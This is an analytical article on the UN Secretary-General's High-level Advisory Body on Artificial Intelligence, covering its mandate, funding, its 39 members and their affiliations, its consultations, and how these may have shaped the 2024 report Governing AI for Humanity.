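# The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence: its members and its report

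## What the advisory body was asked to do

From October 2023 to autumn 2024, the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) advised on how countries should govern AI together. Secretary-General António Guterres picked its 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society in 33 countries. The Advisory Body published an interim report on 21 December 2023 and a final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in 2024. *Governing AI for Humanity* recommends an international scientific panel on AI, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network for building skills, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

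The members had to address two quite different concerns, frontier risk and development. Frontier risk is severe harm from the most capable AI systems, such as loss of human control or help with weapons of mass destruction. The members named one such risk, "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems", as a possible reason for stronger institutions later. Development concerns are about poorer countries' access to AI's benefits, including skills, data, money and compute (the computing power needed to train and run AI models). For example, a university laboratory might have good programmers but be unable to pay for the processors they need.

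The group included people with a known interest in each, which may have affected the balance of the final report. Before the members met, the UN had already set the subject, the deadlines and the limits of the task, and had chosen the office that would do the staff work. Any of these decisions could also have shaped the text.

### From the 2020 proposal to the launch

The idea goes back to 2020, when Guterres announced a multi-stakeholder advisory body in the UN's *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*. The roadmap was his response to recommendations that a UN panel of 20 independent experts had published the year before and eight round tables had discussed. The body was meant to address three gaps he listed on AI. Developing countries were largely missing from the most prominent forums. More than 160 sets of AI ethics and governance principles existed, with no common platform to bring them together.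 Public authorities needed more expertise to oversee AI and to use it for the 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which UN Member States had set in 2015 for 2030.

"Multi-stakeholder" means including companies, academics and civil society alongside governments. The International Labour Organization, where employers and workers sit with governments, is an old example of including groups other than governments.

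None of the three gaps is about frontier risk. Yet the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, was one of six "champions" of the AI round table, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft also took part. The emphasis on development therefore predates the appointment of the body's members by three years, and Guterres arrived at it after a consultation in which people concerned about frontier risk were well placed.

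The body Guterres proposed in 2020 also differed in its membership, which was to consist of organisations, including Member States, UN entities, companies, academic institutions and civil society groups. He renewed the proposal in April 2023 in the UN's *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), a policy brief for the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that Member States adopted in September 2024. In the brief, he raised frontier risk indirectly, by asking Member States to consider another advisory board's suggestion of a fund for research on "existential risks that could arise from ungoverned AI evolution".

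By August 2023, the UN planned to appoint experts who would serve in their personal capacity. In a public call on its *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* page, it sought candidates from government, industry, civil society and academia, who could nominate themselves. Nominations closed on 31 August. The criteria were loose, covering "leading, relevant expertise" in the governance or use of AI and the nominee's suitability, capacity and willingness to contribute. A parallel call for short papers on the main issues and possible models of global AI governance ran until 30 September.

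UN sources differ on how many people were nominated. The Digital Cooperation Fund, which paid for much of the work, gives a figure of more than 1,800 nominations from 128 countries in its annual report, *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2025). The UN's own page about the Advisory Body gives "over 2,000". On either figure, Guterres chose about one nominee in fifty.

His staff ran the selection jointly with the UN's human rights office, and the organisers invited UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, to help, according to the project document, the Digital Cooperation Fund's *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The selected group had 20 women and 19 men. This was more than the UN had first planned, as an earlier UN page, *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the size as "up to 32 experts".

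Guterres launched the group on 26 October 2023. In press remarks published by the UN (2023), he spoke at length about how developing economies could use AI to skip outdated technologies, and about the concentration of expertise in "a handful of companies and countries". He addressed frontier risk only in half a sentence, saying that, "without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios", the malicious use of AI could already undermine trust in institutions and threaten democracy. He asked for preliminary recommendations by the end of the year on international governance, a shared understanding of risks, and ways of using AI to speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals. He promised the members independence, but they had a fairly clear idea of his priorities when they first met, online, the next day.

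### The terms of reference

The formal mandate is short. The terms of reference run to nine paragraphs and fit on one page of the final report's annexes.

The terms of reference first set the task, to "undertake analysis and advance recommendations for the international governance of artificial intelligence". That wording includes neither frontier risk nor development. The second paragraph sets the size at 38 members plus a "member Secretary", which makes 39, and requires balance by gender, age, geography and area of expertise. Members serve in their personal capacity, so a technology company executive on the Advisory Body did not formally speak for the company, and the company did not have to stand by anything in the report. This rule determines who is answerable for the text, but it can do little about what members believe or who pays their salaries.

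The members must consult widely with governments, companies, academia, civil society and international organisations, and they may set up working groups. The Secretary-General selects them from the nominations of Member States and the public call. The body has two co-chairs and an executive committee, on which every stakeholder group, including companies and civil society, must have a seat.

The Advisory Body had one year to do its work, and the Secretary-General could extend that period. Its first report, with a "high-level analysis of options", was due by 31 December 2023, and its second by 31 August 2024.

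Under the terms, the second report "may provide detailed recommendations" on the functions, form and timelines of a new international agency for AI. The word "may" left the members free to design an agency or only discuss the idea. Under the following paragraph, they also had to avoid duplicating existing forums, build on existing platforms and respect current UN structures. These requirements made it easier to stop at discussion, because a new agency would be hard to reconcile with all of them.

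The same paragraph requires members to "fully respect" UN structures and "national, regional, and industry prerogatives" in the governance of AI. A prerogative is a right to decide that belongs to one party. States have such rights in law, but it is much less clear what prerogatives a company would have in governance. Perhaps they include choosing when to release a model or which safety tests to run first. The terms do not define them. The phrase could be a courtesy to the standards and voluntary schemes that companies already had or, on a stronger reading, an instruction to leave certain company decisions alone.

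This bears on the charge of capture, which is what happens when a rule-making or advisory process comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to govern. An example would be a committee on the testing of AI models whose company executives persuade the other members to keep testing voluntary. The UN knew of this danger. In its policy brief of April 2023, Guterres wanted small firms and start-ups involved as well as large companies, so that "narrow corporate interests do not dominate the discussion". But the clause on prerogatives bound all 39 members, including the companies' critics. If the final report is gentle with companies, that would not by itself show that the executives in the group got their way, because the mandate already leaned in that direction.

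### Money and staff

Under the last paragraph of the terms, a small secretariat in the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology (the Envoy's office) would assist the members. Funding would come from "extrabudgetary donor resources", meaning voluntary contributions outside the UN's regular budget.

The last page of the final report lists 14 donors that gave money or help in kind: eleven governments, the European Union, the international organisation of French-speaking countries and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropy of eBay's founder. No AI company is among them. Ten of the 14 paid into the Digital Cooperation Fund, whose accounts appear in the UN Development Programme's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2025).

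| Donor named in the final report | Paid into the fund, 2023–2024 (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1,081,081 |
| Germany | 753,086 |
| Saudi Arabia | 648,000 |
| Finland | 545,292 |
| Switzerland | 509,480 |
| United Arab Emirates | 500,000 |
| Omidyar Network Fund | 350,000 |
| Italy | 217,700 |
| Singapore | 110,000 |
| Czech Republic | 19,880 |

The fund also paid for other work, such as safeguards for digital public infrastructure, so these sums are not the cost of the Advisory Body. Two of the fund's largest contributors, the Gates Foundation and Global Impact, are not on the Advisory Body's list. By the end of 2024 the fund had passed on about $2.8 million for all its projects, and only part of that was for the Advisory Body. Japan, the United Kingdom, the European Union and the French-speaking countries' organisation do not appear in the fund's accounts and must have helped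 in some other way.

The budget included no company money, so any company influence would have had to come through the members or the consultations. For donor governments, the Digital Cooperation Fund's project document also provided for a donor group that would meet every quarter, hear updates and give "strategic and technical advice". Most of the governments in the table represent rich countries, and none is in Africa or Latin America. If donors had steered the text towards their own needs, it would probably not have favoured poorer countries' access to AI.

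The Envoy's office deserves at least as much attention as the donors. Its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, was one of the body's 39 members and signed the project document on the office's behalf in November 2023. The first budget was $357,581, about 70 per cent of it for travel. Up to $63,317 was for help in drafting the interim report, including consultants to do research and prepare text. The office had to clear communications about the Advisory Body's work unless the parties agreed otherwise.

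The same document's table of risks includes the members failing to reach consensus in time, which the planners rated as possible and major in impact. Their remedy was analytical support from the Envoy's office and the UN University for the "constructive framing of contentious dilemmas". Framing the dilemmas would give staff some influence over how the members resolved them. The office also had an institutional interest, since one aim of the project was to "cement" the Advisory Body's role as a "key global convenor on AI governance". This doesn't prove that staff steered the members, but it is an obvious explanation, besides the membership, for a recommendation to do more through the UN.

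The project's planners set targets for a balanced group: five regional groups, at least half women, and all stakeholder groups at the meetings. They set no target for the range of opinion on how dangerous AI is.

### The timetable and the decision rule

The members met in person three times, for a total of seven days. The advisory body's slide presentation, also called *Governing AI for Humanity*, gives the dates as 7 and 8 December 2023 in New York, 11 to 13 March 2024 in Geneva, and 28 and 29 May 2024 in Singapore. The rest of their work took place online, in more than 40 working group meetings, and through a round of consultations in the first half of 2024.

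The interim report came out 13 days after the New York meeting ended. Thirty-nine authors could not have drafted such a document from nothing in that time, which helps explain the money for consultants. The final report had more time but was still late. It was due in July 2024 under the project document and on 31 August under the terms, but came out on 19 September.

Three days later, on 22 September, heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact at the Summit of the Future in New York. Guterres had said at the launch that the members' recommendations would feed into the negotiations on the Compact. Three days was too short for the final report to do that, so any influence they had must have come mostly through the interim report and earlier briefings. The final report lists sessions with Member States in January, March and April 2024 among its consultations.

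According to its opening note, the final report represents a "majority consensus", and no member has to endorse every point in it. Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings; "unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous". The note does not define a majority consensus or set a threshold for one, and the annexes include neither a record of votes nor any dissenting opinions.

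Under this rule, no single member could block a sentence, and a minority could be overruled without the text recording its dissent. A member who thought frontier risk was the world's most urgent problem and one who thought it was a distraction could both put their names to the same text. The list of 39 names is therefore better evidence of who had the chance to argue than of what any one member believed about a particular paragraph.

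## Who the 39 members were

Academics were the largest group on the Advisory Body, with 15 of its 39 seats. Ten members were officials, seven worked in business, five came from civil society and two were philanthropists. Many members had more than one job, so these totals depend partly on how one classifies each person.

### The count by occupation

The table below groups members by their posts in *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), the list the UN issued at the launch. If the list gives two posts for a member, the table uses the first. Academia means universities and research institutes. Officials work for governments, parliaments, courts, regulators or the UN itself. Business covers organisations that sell products or services, and civil society covers other nonprofits and independent experts.

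Jaan Tallinn is an exception to this rule. The list describes him only as co-founder of a research centre at Cambridge, but his biography in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* is mostly about giving and investing money, so he appears under philanthropy.

| Group | Member | Country on the UN list | Post in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | Anna Abramova | Russia | Head of AI centre, Moscow State Institute of International Relations |
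| Academia | Paolo Benanti | Italy | Franciscan friar and lecturer, Pontifical Gregorian University |
| Academia | Virginia Dignum | Portugal/Netherlands | Professor, Umeå University |
| Academia | Arisa Ema | Japan | Associate professor, University of Tokyo |
| Academia | Wendy Hall | United Kingdom | Professor, University of Southampton |
| Academia | Andreas Krause | Switzerland | Professor, ETH Zurich |
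| Academia | Maria Vanina Martinez Posse | Argentina | Research fellow, Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, Barcelona |
| Academia | Petri Myllymäki | Finland | Professor, University of Helsinki |
| Academia | Seydina Moussa Ndiaye | Senegal | Lecturer, Cheikh Hamidou Kane Digital University |
| Academia | Alondra Nelson | United States | Professor, Institute for Advanced Study |
| Academia | Craig Ramlal | Trinidad and Tobago | Head of control systems group, University of the West Indies |
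| Academia | Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem | South Africa | Professor, University of Pretoria |
| Academia | Marietje Schaake | Netherlands | Policy director, Stanford University Cyber Policy Center |
| Academia | Yi Zeng | China | Professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Academia | Zhang Linghan | China | Professor, China University of Political Science and Law |
| Officials | Latifa Al-Abdulkarim | Saudi Arabia | Member of the Shura Council |
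| Officials | Omar Sultan Al Olama | United Arab Emirates | Minister of state for AI |
| Officials | Estela Aranha | Brazil | Adviser to the justice minister |
| Officials | Carme Artigas | Spain | Secretary of state for digitalisation and AI |
| Officials | Anna Christmann | Germany | Aerospace coordinator of the federal government |
| Officials | Amandeep Singh Gill | None given | UN Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology |
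| Officials | He Ruimin | Singapore | Chief AI officer of the government |
| Officials | Haksoo Ko | South Korea | Chairman of the data protection regulator |
| Officials | Philip Thigo | Kenya | Government adviser |
| Officials | Jimena Viveros | Mexico | Chief of staff to a Supreme Court justice |
| Business | Ran Balicer | Israel | Chief innovation officer, Clalit Health Services |
| Business | Ian Bremmer | United States | President, Eurasia Group |
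| Business | Natasha Crampton | New Zealand | Chief responsible AI officer, Microsoft |
| Business | Hiroaki Kitano | Japan | Chief technology officer, Sony |
| Business | James Manyika | Zimbabwe | Senior vice president, Google |
| Business | Mira Murati | Albania | Chief technology officer, OpenAI |
| Business | Nazneen Rajani | India | Lead researcher, Hugging Face |
| Civil society | Abeba Birhane | Ethiopia | Senior adviser, Mozilla Foundation |
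| Civil society | Nighat Dad | Pakistan | Executive director, Digital Rights Foundation |
| Civil society | Mohamed Farahat | Egypt | Legal consultant, North African internet governance forum |
| Civil society | Rahaf Harfoush | France | Digital anthropologist |
| Civil society | Sharad Sharma | India | Co-founder, iSPIRT Foundation |
| Philanthropy | Vilas Dhar | United States | President, Patrick J. McGovern Foundation |
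| Philanthropy | Jaan Tallinn | Estonia | Co-founder, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk |

Several placements are debatable. Bremmer's firm, Eurasia Group, sells advice on political risk, but he also teaches at Columbia University. Balicer is an executive at Israel's largest health care organisation and a tenured professor of public health. Neither worked for a company that develops AI for sale. Leaving them out reduces the business group to five members, all from technology companies, and that is the better number for judging capture by the industry.

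Al-Abdulkarim sat in the Shura Council, the Saudi consultative assembly, and taught computer science at King Saud University. Counting her as an academic would reduce the number of officials to nine. Schaake had a post at Stanford, but she had been a member of the European Parliament for ten years and sat on the advisory board of Access Now, a digital rights group. She could be counted as civil society. Abramova's institute belongs to the Russian foreign ministry, which makes her close to an official. Sharma's think tank is a nonprofit, but he had made more than two dozen private investments and had run research teams at Yahoo and AT&T.

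Depending on how these people are classified, and whether Tallinn is counted as an investor, the body had 13 to 18 academics, nine to 11 officials, five to nine business members and four to six members from civil society. Academics are the largest group on any of these counts, and business members always hold less than a quarter of the seats.

### The count by region

The next table uses the UN's regional groups. Its Western group is the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes Israel and New Zealand, plus the United States.

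| Regional group | Academia | Officials | Business | Civil society | Philanthropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western group | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Asia-Pacific | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Africa | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| No country (Gill) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 39 |

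The Western group held 36 per cent of the seats on the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI but has 15 per cent of the Member States (29 of 193), by the regional totals in the body's final report. Africa held 15 per cent of the seats and has 28 per cent of the states. Asia-Pacific's share of the seats was about the same as its share of the states.

Guterres gave a more even picture in January 2024, when he met reporters in Davos with several of the members and described the group as half from the North and half from the South (United Nations, *Secretary-General's joint press encounter with members of the UN High-level Advisory Body*). By nationality, this is about right. Eighteen members are from Africa, Latin America, or Asia-Pacific countries other than Japan and South Korea. Counting Gill, a former Indian ambassador, would bring the total to 19.

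But nationality is a poor guide to where members worked. The list gives Manyika's country as Zimbabwe, Murati's as Albania and Crampton's as New Zealand, though all three were executives of American companies. It identifies only three members as American, none of whom worked for a technology company. Nine members had American employers: those three, the three executives, and Rajani, Schaake and Birhane.

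The same adjustment reduces the global South's 18 members to 14, because Manyika, Rajani, Birhane and Martinez Posse had built careers at companies or institutes in richer countries. Three of those 14 worked in Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which can afford compute, and two in China, which develops its own advanced models. That leaves nine of the 39 members, far fewer than half, who lived with the shortages behind the development concerns: Dad, Sharma, Farahat, Ndiaye, Ruttkamp-Bloem, Thigo, Aranha, Ramlal and Viveros. Someone who has left a poor country may still care a great deal about it.

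### The chairs and rapporteurs

Four members held office. Manyika and Artigas were the co-chairs, and Bremmer and Schaake were the co-rapporteurs.

Manyika had worked on both technology and development. He earned his first degree at the University of Zimbabwe and later chaired the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm. He was also vice chair of President Obama's Global Development Council. While he co-chaired the Advisory Body, he was vice chair of the committee that advised the US president on AI. Sympathy for poorer countries among the co-chairs could therefore have come from Manyika, the Google executive.

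Artigas had written much of Spain's digital policy, including its national AI strategy. At Davos, Manyika told reporters that she had been leading negotiations in the EU, which was then settling its AI law. He also called her a former minister, so she had left the Spanish government within about three months of her appointment to the body. She stayed on as co-chair, and at a press conference in August 2024 she stressed that she did not represent Spain, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology* (2024). Manyika, the other co-chair, kept his company post throughout.

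A rapporteur at the UN usually prepares a meeting's report or oversees its preparation, according to InforMEA's *Rapporteur*, an entry in the UN's glossary for environmental treaties. The word can also mean someone a body appoints to look into an issue and report back. The Advisory Body's terms of reference do not mention rapporteurs, so this general meaning is the best guide to what Bremmer and Schaake did. They probably had more say over the wording than an ordinary member, but there is no record of how much they drafted themselves and how much they left to staff and consultants.

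Bremmer's news company, GZERO Media, covered the final report in *The UN unveils plan for AI* and disclosed in the article that he had been a rapporteur.

The same four people served as "the Advisory Body's Executive Committee", as Bremmer, Artigas and the other two wrote in their December 2023 article, *What Global AI Governance Must Do*. Every stakeholder group was supposed to have a seat on the committee, but by the rule used in the first table, two members came from business, one from government, one from academia and none from civil society. The UN may have classified Schaake, or even Bremmer, differently.

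The committee's geographic range was even narrower. Three of its members came from the Western group and the fourth worked for Google. No one who lived in a poorer country held any of the four offices, so if development concerns prevailed in the final report, it was not because their most direct representatives ran the meetings.

Below the committee, members split into five working groups: opportunities and enablers, risks and challenges, interoperability, alignment with norms and values, and international institutions. The interim report names these groups but does not list their members. This is a gap in the evidence, because a person's influence on the section about risks would have depended a lot on whether they sat in the group that discussed them.

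### Companies with and without a member

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony each had an executive on the Advisory Body. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, had a researcher, Rajani. No members came from Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia or any Chinese company. Both members from China were academics, although Zeng also sat on a national committee for AI governance and Zhang advised the industry ministry.

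The members from companies had different backgrounds. Murati oversaw research, product and safety teams at OpenAI and had led the work on ChatGPT and GPT-4. Kitano had been an AI researcher for about 40 years. Crampton was a lawyer who ran Microsoft's office for responsible AI. Her job included contributing to debates about new laws and standards, so of the company members she came closest to having a professional interest in what the body recommended about rules.

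Two of these five changed jobs around the time of the body's work. Rajani left Hugging Face and founded Collinear AI, a start-up that helps businesses adopt open-source language models. Murati was an OpenAI executive throughout the body's work and announced her departure on 25 September 2024, six days after the final report came out.

At the press conference in August 2024, a journalist asked Artigas whether technology companies had too much influence on the work. Artigas disagreed and pointed to the presence of NGOs and academics. Ndiaye thought it useful to have the companies' view alongside the others. Artigas was right about the numbers, since only five of the 39 members came from technology companies. But her answer did not address who held the leadership posts. A company executive was one of the two chairs, while the longest-standing critics of large technology companies, such as Dad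 and Birhane, were neither chairs nor rapporteurs.

### Two philanthropists

The UN's short description of Tallinn lists one affiliation, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which studies threats to human survival. The longer biography adds that he helped to found Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and gives money to organisations that work on existential and catastrophic risks. The centre and the institute had used the AI round table to argue their case to the UN years before he joined the advisory body.

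Longterm Wiki, a reference site that compiles figures from other sources, estimates that he gave more than $51 million in 2024 and more than $150 million over his lifetime, with about 86 per cent for AI safety. These secondary estimates show only the rough scale of his giving. The site describes the Survival and Flourishing Fund as his main channel for grants. The fund runs grant-making rounds through what it calls the "S-Process" and publishes the grants it has recommended.

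Tallinn also invests in AI. He represented investors on DeepMind's board before Google bought the company. He led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, according to Longterm Wiki. Anthropic had no executive on the Advisory Body, but Tallinn was an early backer of the company.

Tallinn's donations and investments give him interests that can conflict. Strict international limits on the most capable systems would suit the causes he funds but could reduce the value of an AI company, although a company that markets itself on safety might benefit from them. His donations are better evidence of his beliefs than his investments are, if only because donations earn him no return.

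Dhar ran the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds uses of AI for public purposes. The UN's biography describes him as a "voice on human equity in an AI-enabled world". His foundation's money goes to spreading the benefits of AI, whereas Tallinn's goes mostly to preventing a disaster. Each man had one seat, so the two concerns had equal weight among the philanthropists. Neither man's organisation is on the Advisory Body's list of donors.

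### Signatures and earlier work

Manyika, Murati, Tallinn and Zeng signed a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published it in May 2023, five months before the launch.

Two of those four were company executives, so the companies and the people worried about frontier risk overlapped. Any sentence about uncontrollable AI in the final report did not necessarily come from Tallinn, because a co-chair from Google had publicly endorsed the same worry.

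The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023, which Tallinn signed, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A pause would clearly have held back OpenAI, which had made GPT-4, whereas the May statement committed no company to anything. Support for the letter is therefore better evidence that a member would accept limits on companies for the sake of safety.

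Other members had professional reasons to think about severe harm. Rajani had led research on AI safety and alignment at Hugging Face. Viveros was finishing a doctoral thesis on AI, autonomous weapons and international peace. Gill had been India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament and had a doctorate on how states learn about nuclear matters in international forums. His experience with treaties and inspections could have made him more supportive of an international agency for AI, or more aware of how hard it is to create one.

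Experience in development was more common. Ndiaye had overseen the purchase of Senegal's supercomputer and helped draft the African Union's AI strategy. Ramlal had helped develop open data strategies for Caribbean countries, and Sharma's think tank had designed much of India's public digital infrastructure. Thigo led Kenya's technical work with a global partnership on development data. Abramova had contributed to reports on the digital economy for the UN's trade and development agency. Zeng had both kinds of experience, as founding director of a Center for Long-term AI and leader of a network on AI for the Sustainable Development Goals.

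Many members had also written documents like this one before. Ruttkamp-Bloem led the expert group that drafted the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics for UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, and Al-Abdulkarim and Zeng served on it. Dignum and Tallinn had been on the EU's expert group on AI. Dhar, Dignum, Ema and Ndiaye had worked with the Global Partnership on AI, a forum of mostly rich countries. People with this background know what international bodies usually accept, so they may have left out more radical ideas without anyone telling them to.

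### Four explanations of the report

Three possible explanations for what the final report contains come from the body's membership, and a fourth comes from its mandate. Each leads to predictions that can be checked against the report's text, the surveys and governments' later decisions.

If company members kept obligations light, the recommendations would probably rely on voluntary disclosure and shared standards, and give companies seats on any new bodies that discuss them. They would probably not include licences for advanced models, compulsory tests or a charge on companies to fund poorer countries' access. A firm duty that cost Google or OpenAI money would be evidence against this explanation, but help with skills and compute would not, since it also creates customers. Because the terms included a clause on "industry prerogatives", light obligations alone would not be enough to support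 the explanation. There would also have to be signs that the obligations were lighter than the terms required.

If safety-minded members influenced the report, extreme risks should get more space and more precise treatment than Guterres's own priorities would suggest, including thresholds for action, red lines and plans for monitoring. But there were few such members, and a majority could overrule them, so their influence should show up more in the discussion than in the numbered recommendations. Manyika's account at Davos is consistent with a modest influence of this kind. He told reporters that some members had wanted to concentrate on long-term risks and others on immediate issues, but that the disagreement did not last "very, very long" because the group became practical. He had an interest in presenting the group as united, and a short argument can end in a compromise or in one side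 giving up.

The membership fits better with the idea that officials and members from the global South put development first. Together they made up 22 of the 39, counting by nationality, or 20 without the two who worked for technology companies, which is a narrow majority either way. If they put development first, one would expect the report to propose money, training and compute for poorer countries, and a forum in which every state has a place. Manyika reported that members from the South tended to be optimistic about AI but worried about being left out, which would lead to such proposals. They would only have to care less about frontier risk, not dismiss it. However, the 22 are not known to have formed a bloc, and officials from Germany and Kenya may have wanted quite different things. Guterres had also asked for most of this in 2020, so only a development proposal that he had not already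 made would be evidence of the members' influence.

The fourth explanation is that the mandate, the secretariat and Member States set the report's limits, and that another 39 people would have written much the same thing. If so, the report should closely match UN documents from before October 2023, favor existing UN bodies, and propose a modest new office but no new agency. Some members should also be bolder in their own writing.

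Guterres told reporters at Davos that he had given the members no instructions about what the UN wanted: "I shut up completely." Manyika recalled only an instruction to be independent, ambitious and bold. Their accounts suggest that the Secretary-General didn't steer the members directly, but the important limits were in writing before anyone met. Gill also gave the process continuity that no other member did. Before he headed the Envoy's office, he had been executive director of the panel whose report led to the 2020 roadmap.

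It is hard to tell whether the report's emphasis on development came from the mandate or the members, because Guterres chose the members. If Guterres cared most about development, he could have said so in a speech or appointed people who already agreed with him, and the report would look the same. Issues on which the members had reason to depart from the mandate are more useful evidence. The best example is a new international agency, which the terms of reference made awkward to propose but which the members most worried about losing control of AI had the strongest reason to want.

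## The consultations and surveys behind the report

Between January and August 2024 the members also heard from officials, companies, academics and campaigners, and the Envoy's office ran two surveys of experts for them. If most of these people cared more about development than about frontier risk, the final report's emphasis could have come from them, whatever the members thought beforehand.

According to its final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI received more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. Its members or staff took part in more than 40 meetings and briefings. They also held 18 "deep dives", expert discussions of a single subject, with more than 500 participants. The body's slide presentation adds that the submissions came from 43 countries, and estimates that 2,000 people took part in some way.

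The counts are approximate. The United Nations page on the final report gives the number of consultation sessions as more than 50 instead of 40, and the annex on deep dives lists 19 sessions, not 18. The numbers also overlap, because the Envoy's office invited people from the deep dives to answer the surveys. The same expert could have attended a session, sent in comments and filled in both questionnaires.

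The deadline for written comments was 31 March, and the deep dives ran from 29 March to 24 May. Both came after the members' meeting in Geneva, so they could discuss most of this material in person only at the Singapore meeting at the end of May. Few members can have read 250 submissions. Most members probably knew them through the secretariat's summaries, which would have given the staff another way to influence the text.

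### Where the engagements took place

The annex on engagements has 47 entries, each labelled by region. Seventeen are labelled European (including two Eastern European), ten global, seven North American, six Asian, three Latin American, two Middle Eastern and two African. The labels are rough. For example, a dialogue between the African Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counts as European.

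An engagement could be small. One of the two African entries, dated 25 March, matches a two-hour expert meeting described in AI4D's *Submission to the UN on the UN Interim Report*. Other entries are large conferences, such as Davos and the Mobile World Congress, where it is hard to know how much the members listened rather than presented.

Some of the hosts had ties to members. The list includes Abramova's institute in Moscow, a symposium at Stanford, where Schaake worked, and the US National AI Advisory Committee, where Manyika was vice chair. It also includes a visit to Silicon Valley. None of the listed organisations works mainly on frontier risk. The closest is Mila, the Montreal AI institute of Yoshua Bengio, who had warned publicly about losing control of AI. The subject could have come up at any of these events, but nobody seems to have arranged one around it.

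### The subjects of the deep dives

The deep dives covered 15 subjects. Peace and security had three sessions, and agriculture and standards had two each. The other twelve subjects had one session each:

- education
- intellectual property and content
- children
- faith
- open source and the direction of technology
- the impact of AI on society
- gender
- data
- the future of work
- the environment
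- health
- the rule of law, human rights and democracy

None of these titles refers to loss of control or to the safety of advanced models. Experts could have raised either topic under peace and security, standards or open source. The final report's box on security is mainly about autonomous weapons and the laws of war, although it includes a request for states to keep "powerful and potentially autonomous AI systems" away from criminals and terrorists. The box on open source mentions that companies often give safety as a reason for secrecy, but it is mostly about the benefits of openness.

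The session on the direction of technology did affect how members described the future. They wrote that it supported their view that two paths were still open, one toward ever larger models from fewer and fewer companies and the other toward a variety of small and medium-sized models from many developers. They wanted their recommendations to make the second path more likely. The choice between these paths is about who owns AI, and someone worried about frontier risk would also have asked whether anyone could control the largest models and how many developers should be able to build them.

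Development does not appear in the titles either, and no session covered compute for poorer countries or who should pay for it. But education, agriculture, gender, work, the environment, health and the rule of law all correspond to Sustainable Development Goals. Specialists in farming or schools will naturally talk about what AI could do for farmers or pupils, and the members wrote that the consultations had made AI's potential for the goals "evident". Different subjects would have brought in different experts, so the choice of these 15 tilted the discussion towards development from the start.

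Parts of the final report come directly from these sessions. The session on children led to a page of proposals, including compulsory assessments of how an AI system affects children and a rule against experimenting on them. The discussion of society led to warnings about addiction, isolation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), and a call for common standards to show where content came from.

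### Written submissions

Anyone could comment on the interim report through an online form. The call for comments, reproduced in eTrade for all's *Interim Report*, included an apology from the organisers for offering the form only in English, which they attributed to a lack of time and money. This made it easier for a London law firm to respond than for a ministry in Dakar. The deadline was not strict, and the Association for Progressive Communications (2024), an international network of digital rights groups, dated its *Feedback to the Interim Report* May 2024.

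Respondents ranged from industry to civil society. Two technology trade associations, CTA and WITSA, filed joint comments. The Envoy's office asked the OECD for its views, and the OECD published them as *OECD Input to the United Nations High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The civil society group AlgorithmWatch, in *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024), accused the members of constructing "a false balance" between risks and opportunities.

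Submission counts partly reflect which groups were organised. In January 2024 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Help the UN design global governance structures for AI*, urged readers to respond and called the consultation a unique opportunity to shape the UN's vision. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them rank frontier risk among the world's most urgent problems. The people most worried about that risk therefore knew about the consultation and were encouraged to respond.

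Members also recruited respondents. Hall, who was on the Advisory Body, invited people to join the "global conversation" in *Making AI work for everyone* (Hall and Hawes, 2024). Other respondents already had links to members. When DTH-Lab, a digital health group, announced its submission, it noted that Balicer and Gill had both served on an earlier commission on the future of health. Neither the recruiting nor the links were improper, but they made the submissions a little less independent of the members than one would assume from the totals.

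The final report summarises the feedback in a single box, by type of respondent. Every group gave its strongest support to the principle that AI governance should rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and other international commitments. Governments asked for data guidelines that protect privacy. Companies wanted clear policies that used existing regulations and kept markets competitive. Universities thought data governance was a short-term priority. Civil society and international organisations wanted developers to have fair access to training data. Some respondents also asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth".

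The box gives no numbers, so a view held by "many" might have come from 20 submissions or 120. The box also does not mention loss of control. Elsewhere, the members wrote that during the consultations they had spoken with people who feared "even extinction", and the footnote cites the May 2023 statement that four of the members had signed. Frontier risk may therefore have come up in the consultations much more often than the summary implies, or the concern may have come mostly from the members themselves.

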